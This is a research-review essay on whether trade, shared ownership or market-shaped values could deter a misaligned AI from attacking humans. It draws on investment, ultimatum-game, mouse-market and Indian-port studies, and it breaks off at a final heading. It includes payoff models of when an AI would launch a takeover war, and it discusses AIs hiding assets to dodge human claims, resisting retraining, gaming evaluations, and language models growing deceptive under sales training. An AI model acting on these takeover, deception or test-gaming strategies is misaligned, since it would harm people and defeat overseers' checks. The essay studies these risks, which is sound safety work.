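About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israelis from an internet survey panel to receive investments worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 were a control group and received nothing. Of the 1,036, 414 got Israeli assets (a share index, a bank or a telecoms company), 416 got the Palestinian equivalents, and 206 got vouchers to spend on an index fund, nearly always the Israeli one.

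Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings. They could also choose to do nothing, but anyone who didn't enter a decision lost that tenth. Jha and Shayo sent no political messages and asked about politics in separate surveys, so that participants wouldn't connect the surveys with the trading. This seems to have worked, since only eight people mentioned politics when asked what researchers could learn from the study.

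The main division between left and right in Israeli politics is over the conflict with the Palestinians. The left wants to restart peace talks and the right is sceptical of them.

| | Control group | Assigned investments |
|---|---|---|
| **Voted for the left** | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| **Voted for the right** | 35.8% | 31.2% |

The second column includes the 196 people who turned the investments down, so it probably understates the effect on those who accepted. The statistical evidence is stronger for the rise on the left than for the fall on the right. Jha and Shayo had recruited extra swing voters, who change their minds more easily. When they reweighted the sample to match the previous election, the estimated effect was a gain of 4.3 points for the left and a loss of 5.1 for the right.

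A follow-up survey a year later included 943 of the participants. People assigned investments were still more likely to say they would vote for the left, by 4.9 percentage points, and less likely to say they would vote for the right, by 3.1 points. They also remained somewhat more willing to make concessions for peace, but that difference could now be due to chance.

### Protecting an investment, or learning what conflict costs

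Moves towards peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so participants might have voted for left-wing parties to increase the value of their shares. To test this, Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the treatment group the weekend before the election. These people no longer had a financial stake in the result, yet their votes shifted about twice as much as those of people who still held assets. People with more money in shares on election day also did not shift further than people with less.

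Jha and Shayo think that following the market taught participants what conflict costs the country. People assigned investments read more financial newspapers and knew more about how Israeli shares had performed. They also tended to expect a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, although this was clear only among those who hadn't traded shares recently. They were no more likely to expect to benefit personally. Jha and Shayo call this part of their analysis exploratory. Greater attention to economic issues and higher hopes for the economy together account for only about 30 percent of the increased support for peace initiatives.

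Their test of the financial motive is also weak evidence about large fortunes. During the trading, a 1 percent rise in the right's predicted vote share went with a 1.59 percent fall in the Israeli shares. Someone with $100 of shares would lose $1.59, and a single voter can't swing an election by 1 percent. An AI system that owned a large part of the economy and could decide by itself to start a war would have far more reason to consider its portfolio. Jha and Shayo accept that larger stakes might influence people directly.

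Israeli and Palestinian assets shifted votes by similar amounts. People with Palestinian assets were 40 percentage points more likely to name peaceful relations with neighbours as the main influence on their asset's value, but they followed their investments less closely, and those investments performed worse. These differences make the two groups hard to compare. Still, people became more favourable to peace without owning part of the other side's economy, so the experiment is weak evidence that owning each other's companies keeps two sides from fighting.

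Jha, Shayo and Weiss, in *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, studied participants in the same trial and found that trading made them about 6 percentage points more likely to say that most people can be trusted. In the control group, 24 percent said so. Trust rose even among people whose shares had fallen in value. Because the participants were the same, this finding extends the original result but does not independently confirm it.

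*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, by Margalit and Shayo, reports a separate experiment in England that gave people money to invest over six weeks. According to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, those who traded shares with real money moved to the right on economic fairness and redistribution, by 11 to 14 percent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Trading with pretend money had no detectable effect. The experiment didn't cover war or peace, but it suggests that people may need real money at stake before they learn much from a market.

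An AI system would probably not need to watch share prices for seven weeks to estimate the damage a war would do, and it might correctly conclude that most of the damage would fall on humans. The Israeli voters seem to have changed their minds because they cared about Israel's economy, but a misaligned AI might not care about the human economy at all.

The experiment is better evidence of how ownership might affect humans, who could also start a war. Voters with savings in the stock market might become more willing to compromise with AI systems. This would be useful if it prevented an unnecessary first strike by humans, but dangerous if the AI were only waiting until it was stronger. The increase in trust could be dangerous for the same reason. Jha and colleagues suggest that investing builds trust because the strangers who manage an investor's money have an incentive to serve the investor's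 interests, but a misaligned AI might have that incentive only for a while.

### Countries that let money cross their borders

Gartzke argued more broadly in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign-policy interests make states less likely to fight, and that these factors explain the peace usually credited to democracy.

Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found that Gartzke's claim about democracy depended on questionable choices. Gartzke left out observations that involved certain communist countries or came from before 1966, controlled for region and, in Dafoe's view, handled time incorrectly. Another critique, *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, tested whether financial openness was related closely enough to both democracy and peace to explain the link between them. These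 relationships were strong enough in only one test, which covered disputes in the 1980s and used Gartzke's own measure of democracy. There were no openness data for the 1950s.

Both critiques are about whether capitalism explains away the democratic peace. Open capital markets could still reduce conflict even if democracy does too.

Mousseau offers a rival economic explanation. *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* (2013) describes his finding that no two countries with "impersonal economies", where people routinely make contracts with strangers, had fought a fatal conflict in the modern era. If Mousseau is right, people's habit of making contracts within each country matters more than investment between countries. Dafoe didn't find Mousseau's evidence compelling either.

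The bigger problem for the question of ownership is that financial openness measures what governments allow. A country can welcome foreign investors and attract none, or attract many who have no influence on its decisions about war. So even an undisputed link between openness and peace wouldn't show that owners prevent wars to protect what they own.

### Owning a hotel without needing a bed

An AI that no longer wants anything humans make gains nothing from trading with them, but it can still benefit from owning an asset, as long as the asset keeps its value and others honour the claim. If it owns a warehouse, for example, it can rent it out or fill it with its own machines, even if it has no use for the warehouse workers' labour.

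Ownership is sometimes more durable than trade, but many human assets are valuable only because humans want what they produce. An AI that owns a hotel has no use for the rooms, so it gets only money from them. While AI systems still gain from trade with humans, it can spend that money on human work or goods. Once humans have nothing left to sell that any AI wants, the guests' money is useless to it, and a share in the hotel is valuable only as a share in the land, the steel and the electricity supply.

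Those things could still be very valuable to an AI, which would then have a reason to prevent their destruction. But it would have no reason to keep the hotel open. As the owner, it could close the hotel and install computers there without attacking anyone. Ownership can therefore remain a reason for peace after human labour is no longer needed, but it protects the property, and humans benefit only if protecting the property also means leaving them alone.

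### How much would an AI have to own?

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose everything an AI values, whoever owns it, is worth 100. If the AI started a war, it would certainly win, but the war would destroy 20 and leave it with the remaining 80. An AI that already held 40 would gain 40 by attacking, while one that held 85 would lose 5.

Now suppose the AI might lose the war, and that if it lost it would have nothing. If war destroys *D* and the AI's chance of winning is *p*, attacking is worth

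*p* × (100 − *D*).

An AI that holds more than this does better by keeping the peace.

| AI's chance of winning | AI must hold more than this if war destroys 20 | AI must hold more than this if war destroys 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 90 |
| 90% | 72 | 81 |
| 80% | 64 | 72 |
| 50% | 40 | 45 |

The AI that holds 40 would gain from fighting in every row except the last one in the first column, where it would do equally well either way. The AI that holds 85 stays peaceful unless it becomes certain of winning a war that destroys only 10. Better weapons could create those conditions without any change in ownership.

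None of this requires humans to work. The model does require that a war would damage things the AI wants, or that the AI might lose the war. If a war would destroy only schools and churches that mean nothing to the AI, then *D* is zero, however terrible the war would be for humans. The model also assumes that the AI always wants more. An AI whose project needed only 30 would have little reason to risk its 40 to get 80.

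Humans must give up a lot for ownership to keep the peace here. In the top row, they are safe only if they own less than 20, the amount the war would destroy. The earlier $100 bargain had the same kind of limit. Ownership prevents war by giving the AI most of what it could have won, not by making it want less.

Giving AI systems property might also help them win a war against humans, for example if they controlled a power grid. Humans would do better to give them a share of the income without any control, though the systems could still spend that income on computing power, as they could with their earnings from trade.

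### Shares in the other side's companies

Suppose AI enterprises are worth 40 and human enterprises 60. As before, a war the AI is certain to win would leave it with 80.

| Who owns what | AI holds | AI's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Each side owns only its own enterprises | 40 | 40 |
| AI also owns half of the human enterprises | 70 | 10 |
| AI also owns three-quarters of the human enterprises | 85 | −5 |
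| Humans also own half of the AI enterprises | 20 | 60 |

AI holdings in human enterprises reduce the temptation to attack because the AI gains nothing by seizing what it already owns. Human holdings in AI enterprises increase it, because after a successful attack the AI enterprises could stop paying dividends to humans, much as a debtor in medieval Germany could hope to escape a loan by driving out the lender. A government that gave every citizen shares in AI companies might make its citizens richer, but it would give the AI no new reason to leave them in peace.

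Owning shares in AI enterprises would give citizens a reason to keep the peace. If humans held only their own 60 and were certain to win a war that left 80 for them to take, they would gain 20 by attacking. If they also owned half of the AI enterprises, they would already hold 80 and gain nothing. An AI that might otherwise attack because it feared a human first strike could then feel safer, although its own temptation to attack would have grown.

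Swapping shares doesn't by itself deter an all-out attack. If each side gave the other 20 worth of shares, the AI would still hold 40 and gain 40 by attacking. Owning part of the other side's assets gives the AI a reason not to destroy them, but it might still want to seize the rest.

Swaps could do more to prevent smaller conflicts, in which the AI can't take everything. Suppose it could seize a town's power station worth 5 units, but the fighting would cause 12 units of damage to human businesses. If it owned a quarter of those businesses, it would lose 3 units and still gain 2 overall. If it owned half, it would lose 6 and be better off leaving the power station alone.

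An AI could also sell its shares before attacking. Sudden selling might warn people, as capital flight can in a crisis between states, but the AI could sell slowly. A partial remedy might be a limit like Jha and Shayo's, which let participants sell only a tenth of their holdings a week. Among participants who still held assets on election day, those who had started with shares had at least two-thirds of their portfolio in shares. A similar limit would make it harder for an AI to get its money out before an attack, provided that it couldn't pass its losses to someone else through a private deal.

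AI systems could also own shares in each other. In *Saumitra Jha On Using Finance To Build Social Cohesion* (socialscience.international), Jha describes how joint-stock companies let English landowners invest in overseas trade just before the Civil War, so that they shared risks with merchants for the first time. He thinks this had political effects, and he has studied whether shareholders became more likely to support the supremacy of Parliament. But the war still happened, and shared ownership may bring owners closer together without making them gentler towards outsiders, who could include humans.

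### A share is a promise

Jha and Shayo gave the Israeli participants claims on research funds that rose and fell with share prices, rather than actual shares, so the participants had to trust the researchers to pay. An AI with holdings in human enterprises would have to trust humans in the same way, with far more at stake.

The AI that owns 40 in its own enterprises and 45 in human ones could lose the 45 if humans cancelled its shares. If it thinks the chance of that is one in three, those shares are worth only 30 to it. Peace is then worth 70 in total, which is less than it would get by attacking. To stay peaceful, it must be at least 89 percent confident that humans will honour its claims, and present law gives it little reason for that confidence.

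Ownership generally demands more trust than trade does. A seller can stop delivering after one unpaid bill. Gartzke and colleagues note that a foreign factory is exposed to nationalization "in a way that trade is not", and its owner may then lose the whole investment at once. They also cite Montesquieu's observation that merchants with easily moved wealth forced rulers to govern more wisely. An AI might likewise prefer investments that it could quickly move out of human reach. But it could also withdraw those most easily before an attack, so they would often do the least to keep it peaceful.

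As AI systems grew stronger, they could rely less on human courts to protect their property, because they could threaten anyone who tried to take it. Humans who held shares in AI enterprises could not make such threats. An AI could also escape their claims without a war, by moving its best machines to a new company in which humans owned nothing. The humans would then hold shares in a company with little left in it. Only an authority that AI systems obeyed could stop this, perhaps a court that they maintained for their own disputes and that still heard human claims.

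## Fifteen small-scale societies and AI sales agents: does trading change the traders?

An AI that cared about its human shareholders would pay their dividends even if no court could force it to. Trade might produce that kind of concern. For preference change to keep the peace once humans are no longer useful, trade has to change an AI's values in a way that makes it less willing to attack, and that change has to last after trade stops being profitable.

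Good behaviour while trade continues is weak evidence that trading has changed the traders. Two waiters can be equally charming while customers tip, one because he wants the tips and the other because he has come to like the customers. An observer could tell them apart only after the restaurant banned tipping.

### Splitting a day's wage with a stranger

In 1996, the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, surprised economists by how they played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner, and if the partner rejects the offer, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the partner would accept any offer above zero, and the proposer, expecting this, would offer next to nothing. University students usually offer 40 to 45 percent and reject offers of 20 percent about half the time. The Machiguenga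 offered 26 percent on average and rejected only one offer.

In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) investigated whether this was a fluke. Field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, including the Machiguenga, for stakes of a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half. The highest came from the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who played for packs of cigarettes because playing for cash would have looked like gambling.

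To see whether markets explained the differences, the researchers ranked the societies by how often people bought and sold. They stood in a line, and each compared the society he or she had studied with those of the researchers on either side. They swapped places if the order was wrong, until nobody needed to move. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, ranked low because their lives would hardly change if markets disappeared.

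Societies with more trade also had larger settlements and more complex politics, so Henrich and colleagues averaged the rankings for all three. They separately ranked societies by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with others outside the family, as in whale hunting. Together, the two rankings accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. They estimate that moving from the bottom of the combined market ranking (the Hadza) to the top (the Shona, who farm in Zimbabwe) is associated with an offer about 10 percentage points higher.

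A proposer in this game might make a large offer out of self-interest, for fear that a smaller one would be rejected. In most of the societies where Henrich and colleagues could check, people offered more than they needed to, given how rarely others rejected low offers. But the proposers didn't know the rejection rates, so they may just have been cautious.

### Calories from the shop

The follow-up study, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010), dealt with this problem. It reports games with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. It also replaced the ranking with a measure, the share of its calories that a household buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing. This share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 percent in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana.

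In the dictator game, one player divided the money and the other had to accept the split. Nobody could punish a stingy offer. In another game, an onlooker could give up some of his own money to fine a stingy player. The table shows how much higher the estimated offer is for people in a community that buys all its food than for similar people in one that buys none.

| Game | Who can punish a low offer | Difference in offer (percentage points) |
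|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Nobody | 17 |
| Ultimatum game | The partner, by rejecting it | 10 |
| Third-party punishment game | An onlooker, by paying for a fine | 11 |

These estimates adjust for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size, community size and religion. The difference is largest in the dictator game, where it should be smallest if people in market societies were fair only because they feared punishment. In the other two games, it stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for how readily each population punished low offers. Henrich concludes that the results may reflect internalized motives. This is about the best evidence that living with markets goes with a change in what people value, although some players may have worried about what the researchers would think of them.

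The games measure only one kind of fairness, though. In an essay for the website Evonomics, Henrich explains that they bring out the norms people apply to cash dealings with strangers. Someone who offers a stranger little may be very generous at home and keeping the money for his family and neighbours. So markets may change who gets fair treatment more than they change how kind people are overall.

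This would be good for humans, since most humans will be strangers to most AI systems. But a norm that developed through trade might cover only strangers who have something to sell.

### Did the markets come first?

None of this shows that trade made people fair. Henrich and colleagues say in the earlier paper that they cannot tell which caused which. People who already deal fairly with strangers will find it easier to set up a market, and Henrich's theory is that markets and the norms that support them spread together.

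In most cases, people who traded more were no fairer than their neighbours, which is evidence against the idea that trading changes the individual trader. Working for wages had no clear relation to ultimatum offers in six of the societies, but it was related to offers among the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya. In Bolivia, the Tsimane who lived near the market town of San Borja were no fairer than those far upriver. Fairness varied by village, but not with distance from the town.

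One explanation is that fairness is a custom of the community rather than a trait of the individual. A person may queue at the bus stop because everyone in town does, even if she has spent little time in shops. The Mapuche of Chile and their non-Mapuche neighbours have lived side by side and intermarried for more than a century. Yet when researchers asked them to contribute to a common pot, the Mapuche put in about a third of their money and their neighbours 58 percent. If customs this local determine how people treat strangers, an AI might trade with humans for years without picking up any of their customs.

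The Israeli trial did randomly assign people to trade, and trust rose, but they traded shares on a screen and never had to deal fairly with a customer.

The field studies are even less help with what happens after trade ends, because none of the populations had given up markets. But there are hints that habits can persist when they no longer serve a purpose. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often turned down offers of more than half the money, although accepting would have cost them nothing. In their villages, a large gift leaves the receiver in debt to the giver, and players seem to have followed that rule in an anonymous game where no debt could arise. Attitudes can also last a long time, as hostility to Jews did in Germany and tolerance did in some Indian ports, though local institutions may have kept the tolerance going.

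Mousseau makes the boldest claim about how markets affect values. He argues that people who live by making contracts with strangers come to favour law and peace, because they need strangers to be free to trade and to keep their word. Dafoe doubted Mousseau's evidence that countries full of such people don't fight each other. These countries also tend to be rich and well governed, and either of those might keep them peaceful.

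If Mousseau is right, though, AI systems that relied on contracts with one another might come to favour peace even if humans had nothing to sell them. Whether that peace included humans would depend on whether the systems favoured law in general or only the law they needed. A merchant who wants honest courts only because his customers might cheat him has no reason to open them to people who will never be his customers.

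### The price of a mouse

Other experiments suggest that markets make people worse. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a mouse die. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 percent of those who decided alone were willing to accept €10 or less. In another group, each seller had a mouse in his care and bargained with a buyer over up to €20. If they made a deal, they shared the money and the mouse died. In this group, 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade. In a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent of sellers were willing.

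The price of a mouse also fell sharply in the larger market, though competition between sellers can lower a price even if nobody's scruples have changed. When the experimenters offered goods with no moral significance, it made little difference whether people decided alone or in a market.

In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk explains that buyers and sellers share the guilt, and that in a large market each can tell himself that someone else will trade if he doesn't. An AI system that needed such an excuse could use the same one if it were one of a million copies.

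Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, ran the experiment again and got the same main result. But people who decided alone had chosen once, while people in the market had chosen repeatedly. When both groups chose repeatedly, the difference disappeared. Bartling and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to repetition and conclude that neither set of data shows that markets erode moral values.

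This means markets aren't to blame, but it isn't wholly reassuring about trade. Under Salib and Goldstein's scheme, humans and AIs would repeatedly choose between trade and attack, perhaps every day for years. If repetition alone wears down people's reluctance to do harm, an AI might also resist a temptation on the first day and give in on the thousandth. Even if an AI doesn't tire of refusing as a person might, a tiny daily chance of giving in adds up. If that chance were one in a thousand, the AI would have about a two-in-three chance of giving in at least once within three years.

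The mouse experiment recorded only what people did while they were in the market, so it can't show that trading made anyone a worse person. Some of the older research mentioned in Legal Planet (2013) has the same limit. In that research, people acted more selfishly when researchers described a situation in market terms, but the effect could vanish as soon as the description changes. Other research mentioned there found more selfish behaviour among people with training in economics. That effect might last longer, though selfish students may also be more likely to choose economics.

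### Selling a case for a watch

An AI system's dispositions come mainly from training, which adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, so that it produces more of whatever its makers reward. A company can reward sales just as easily as accuracy. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how a model's honesty changes when the model learns from customers which pitches work.

El and Zou used two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion weights. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches for it. Another model then played twenty customers, each with a different life story, who each picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers'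 reasons. They repeated this with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories, and tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

Training made the models more persuasive. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases.

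The table compares each model before and after training with text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win half the time, so the baseline for gains is 50 percent. Another model, GPT-4o, labeled whether the messages misrepresented a product or spread false information, and human checkers mostly agreed with its labels.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
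|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The last two rows show opposite results. After training, Qwen made things up about the news almost three times as often. For example, one version of a trained model read that a bombing in Pakistan had killed at least 78 people and put the figure at 80. Llama became both more accurate and more popular.

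The evidence on sales is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales together with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version with the sales gain misrepresented products only 5.7 percent more often. For the version with the 14 percent rise, the extra deception amounts to about three pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the trained and untrained Llama had the same rate of deception. The abstract's election figures also mix two models, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

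El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by traits such as age, sex and income, without a life story. The gains in persuasion remained. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns rose again on average, but disinformation in elections did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. So training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, but it doesn't always.

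One of the sales pitches may explain why training can lead to invented claims. Asked to sell a case for a sports watch, the untrained model didn't say what the case was made of. After training with text feedback, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description never mentioned. The simulated customers never received the case, so they couldn't check the claim, send the case back, warn their friends or sue. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know things the model hasn't told them, might penalize invented claims.

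Their experiment therefore covers only one part of trade, persuasion. If human merchants are honest, it may be because customers come back, and in this market they never did. An AI might learn to be honest by selling to customers who can check what they bought, and to deceive by selling to customers who can't. This is a problem for humans, who will find it harder to check what an AI sells them as it becomes more capable.

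El and Zou also expect AI agents to do more of the buying. Sellers would then learn from what other AIs reward, and any influence human customers had on the sellers' values would weaken as those customers became less important.

### What a year in a shop does to a model

Years of running a shop change a shopkeeper's brain, whether or not anyone intends it. A typical language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it could run a shop for a year and finish with more notes but the same weights. For trade to change the model's values, somebody has to train it on the records of that trade.

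At present, a company chooses what to train its sales agents on. It could keep the deals that left customers satisfied a month later and discard those that only made a quick sale. Humans might not have this choice for long, because more capable systems may take over their own training.

The fixed weights also complicate the test of whether a disposition outlasts its reward. In El and Zou's tests, the models kept deceiving customers about new products after the rewards had stopped, so in that sense the habit had already outlasted the reward. But they were still doing the job they had learned, and it is unclear whether they would also have lied about something unrelated to sales. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples behaved badly in other areas too. Good habits might spread in the same way, but this finding doesn't show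 that they do.

A lasting disposition would also have to survive new training. Suppose an AI spends ten years selling to people and its owner then retrains it to manage land, where leaving room for a village lowers its score. The new training could reduce or erase any consideration for people it had learned from selling.

Preference change has an advantage over the other channels here, because an AI would have a reason to preserve it. An AI that depends on electricians would be glad to end that dependence, but one that cares about people would want to keep caring, since its future self would otherwise do less for them. Salib and Goldstein expect misaligned systems to resist retraining for the same reason. A system that controlled its own training might therefore keep its concern for humans long after it had stopped needing them. Unfortunately, the argument applies equally to an AI that had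 learned to see humans as easy to cheat.

### Taking the tips away

An experiment could distinguish an AI that follows the reward from one whose values have changed. Researchers would train half of many copies of one model to run a shop whose customers return only if they get a fair deal. They would train the other half for just as long on work without customers, such as sorting invoices. Then they would give every copy 100 units of electricity to divide between its own task and a village that will otherwise have none.

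The experimenter would vary who lives in the village. The villagers would be current customers of the shop in one version, former customers who will never buy again in another, and people the model has never dealt with in the third. The table uses invented numbers to show what the shop-trained copies might give under three explanations of their good behaviour, assuming that the invoice sorters always give 10.

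| Who lives in the village | Follows the reward | Is loyal to old customers | Cares about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who still buy | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Former customers | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| People it never traded with | 10 | 10 | 45 |

Most of the evidence on trade and peace belongs in the top row, where all three explanations predict the same thing. The middle row would show whether good behaviour survives the end of trade. An AI loyal only to its old customers would pass that test, but most of the eight billion people alive will never have dealt with any particular AI, so the bottom row matters more.

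The experimenter could then retrain the shop-trained copies on a job that penalizes them for every unit they give away, and record how long their generosity lasts. It would also help to run a second shop whose customers can't tell when the model has cheated them. If honest dealing in the first shop raised the model's generosity and easy cheating in the second lowered it, developers would know which sort of commerce to train on.

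As with simulated crises, a capable model might recognize the test. If it expected its makers to retrain it for being selfish, it would give 45 in every row, whatever it cared about. It would help to hide the choice among thousands of routine ones, and to give some copies good reason to think that nobody would read the logs. Neither would help much with a model clever enough to suspect both, so the results would be most reliable for less capable models, which people have the least reason to fear.

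### How much would an AI have to care?

Salib and Goldstein's game gives a rough idea of how strong the preference would need to be. Without trade, peace gives each side 3,000, while a one-sided AI attack gives the AI 5,000 and humans nothing. Let *w* be the value the AI places on a unit of human payoff when a unit of its own is worth 1. It will then prefer peace if

3,000 + 3,000*w* > 5,000,

which means that *w* must be above two-thirds. An AI would have to care about humans' gains two-thirds as much as its own, which is more than many people care about strangers.

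Other deterrents can make up part of the difference. Suppose an off-switch stops one AI attack in five, and a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing and humans with 3,000. Attacking is then worth 4,000 + 600*w*, and a *w* of 0.42 is enough for peace.

Caring about humans also reduces the danger of a first strike. If the AI expects humans to attack, striking back leaves each side with 1,000, while holding back leaves it with nothing and humans with 5,000. It will hold back if *w* is above a quarter. An AI that cared enough about humans to keep the peace would therefore keep it even if it feared them. No amount of trade achieved this in the original game. Humans would still be tempted to attack such an AI, unless they cared about it in return.

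Human labour doesn't appear in any of these sums, so preference change could keep the peace after people had nothing left to sell. But it needs a large *w*, and it isn't clear that commerce would produce one, or even raise *w* at all. In Henrich's populations, buying all of one's food rather than none was associated with giving away another 17 percent of a day's wage, but markets may not have caused the difference. In El and Zou's experiment, training models to win customers made them less honest more often than it made them more honest.

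Training an AI to care about people seems more direct than hoping it will learn to care by trading with them. But if an AI is misaligned, that training has already failed, so trade would have to instill the concern for people that deliberate training did not.

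## Trading ports of medieval India: institutions that outlasted the trade

Shared institutions can keep two sides peaceful even if neither comes to like the other. But they would help humans only if they kept working after one side had nothing left to sell.

The best evidence that commercial peace might outlast the trade that produced it comes from India. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) found that towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded overseas in the Middle Ages had far fewer riots between the two groups centuries later. Salib and Goldstein cite this study as evidence that gains from trade keep the peace, but Muslims had lost their hold on overseas trade long before the first riot in Jha's data.

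### A network that nobody could steal

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. The Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, also created the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims could not attend. Ludovico di Verthema of Rome got into Mecca around 1503 and described the crowds of merchants from India. When people there found out he was a Christian, they sold him into slavery.

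A robber could take a merchant's cargo but not his contacts in Mecca. Copying his trading network was no easier, because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it, and a few Hindu merchants starting their own would have had hardly anyone to trade with. Hindus could copy overland trade by splitting a long route into short stages, each handled by a local merchant, but they couldn't split a voyage across the Indian Ocean this way.

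A minority with this kind of advantage may become rich enough to be worth robbing. Jha thinks this happened to Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa, whose family networks kept competitors out. In the Indian ports, any Muslim, even a recent convert, could follow the pilgrim routes and start trading. Competition among Muslim merchants gave their Hindu customers a share of the gains through better prices.

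Jha draws three conditions for lasting tolerance from this history and a formal model. The two groups must do complementary work, it must be hard for either to copy or seize what makes the other useful, and they must have a peaceful way to share the gains. An earlier overview of the research, *Maintaining peace across ethnic lines*, calls all three necessary.

To see why complementary work matters, suppose a powerful Hindu merchant is considering attacking a Muslim one. If both sell cloth in the same town, he can take his victim's stock and frighten off a competitor. If the Muslim merchant ships the Hindu merchant's cloth to Arabia, the Hindu merchant can still take the stock, but he will pay more for shipping the next year.

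In fifteenth-century Spain, many Jews converted to Christianity, some by force. Spanish rulers had relied on Jews for administrative skills, but could now get those skills from the converts. Jha thinks the Jews were expelled at the end of the century partly because their skills had become easy to replace.

### Guilds, clinics and forbidden voyages

Even a valuable trade could break down in a bad year, so people in the ports had good reason to protect it. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed an untold number of people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so he could settle in the neighbouring port.

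In Gujarat and Malabar, on the west coast, merchant guilds and groups with both Hindu and Muslim members organized boycotts and joint petitions when someone powerful threatened one community. Muslim traders paid for water projects and even Hindu temples. Other customs kept Hindus' and Muslims' work separate. Craftsmen often took apprentices only from their own community, and under a custom called *kaala-paani* ("black water"), Hindu communities cast out members who sailed offshore.

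The best-documented example is the Bohras, a Gujarati community that converted from Hinduism to Islam in the eleventh century and whose name comes from a verb meaning "to trade". Their religious leader still has a say in what work they do. One Bohra told an ethnographer that his brother, who ran a failing hardware shop in Mombasa, had asked permission to sell food instead. The leader told him to stay in hardware, and he did. Bohras also pay for clinics that treat their neighbours, and send help to people of other faiths after disasters and riots.

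In 2007 a Bohra Muslim in Surat, a port in Gujarat, told Jha about looking for a flat in a mostly non-Muslim neighbourhood. The residents refused to rent to a Muslim, then changed their minds when they learned that the applicant was a Bohra. They tolerated members of a community they knew, and might not have rented to other Muslims.

### Riots in the old ports

The Portuguese reached the Indian Ocean in 1498 and ruined several ports, often by blockade. Dutch and English competition did further damage, and by the early 1700s Muslim dominance of the ocean trade had ended. Jha's riot records begin in 1850, roughly 150 years later.

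He compared 59 medieval ports with other towns that existed in 1901, including some that had natural harbours but had never become medieval ports.

| Towns | Number | Had any Hindu–Muslim riot, 1850–1950 | Riots per town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| All other towns | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |
| Natural harbours that were not medieval ports | 53 | 17% | 0.92 |

The 59 ports had only eight riots between them in a century, in which eight people died. After adjusting for location and other differences, Jha found that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were around 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. Between 1950 and 1995 they still had fewer than half as many. But most of the ports had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995.

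The comparison with other harbours is weaker than it looks. The published averages imply that one harbour town had 40 riots and the other 52 had nine between them. Without that town, the harbours averaged 0.17 riots, hardly more than the medieval ports. But the harbours had a smaller share of Muslims than the medieval ports, so they may have had fewer occasions for a riot.

Muslim traders might have picked towns that were already tolerant. To address this, Jha used natural harbours, which don't depend on a town's tolerance, to predict which towns became medieval ports, and then checked whether those towns had fewer riots. His estimates all suggest that they did, but they are imprecise. Of six estimates of whether a town had any riot, only one is even weakly distinguishable from zero. Medieval trade probably did have a lasting effect, but its size is uncertain.

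Thirteen of the medieval ports had silted up by 1901, so ships could no longer reach them. In most of Jha's comparisons, they were still 20 to 27 points less likely to have had a riot. In the strictest comparison, the gap shrinks to about 10 points and could be due to chance. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than others, so modern shipping doesn't seem to explain why the old ports were peaceful.

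### Did the need really end?

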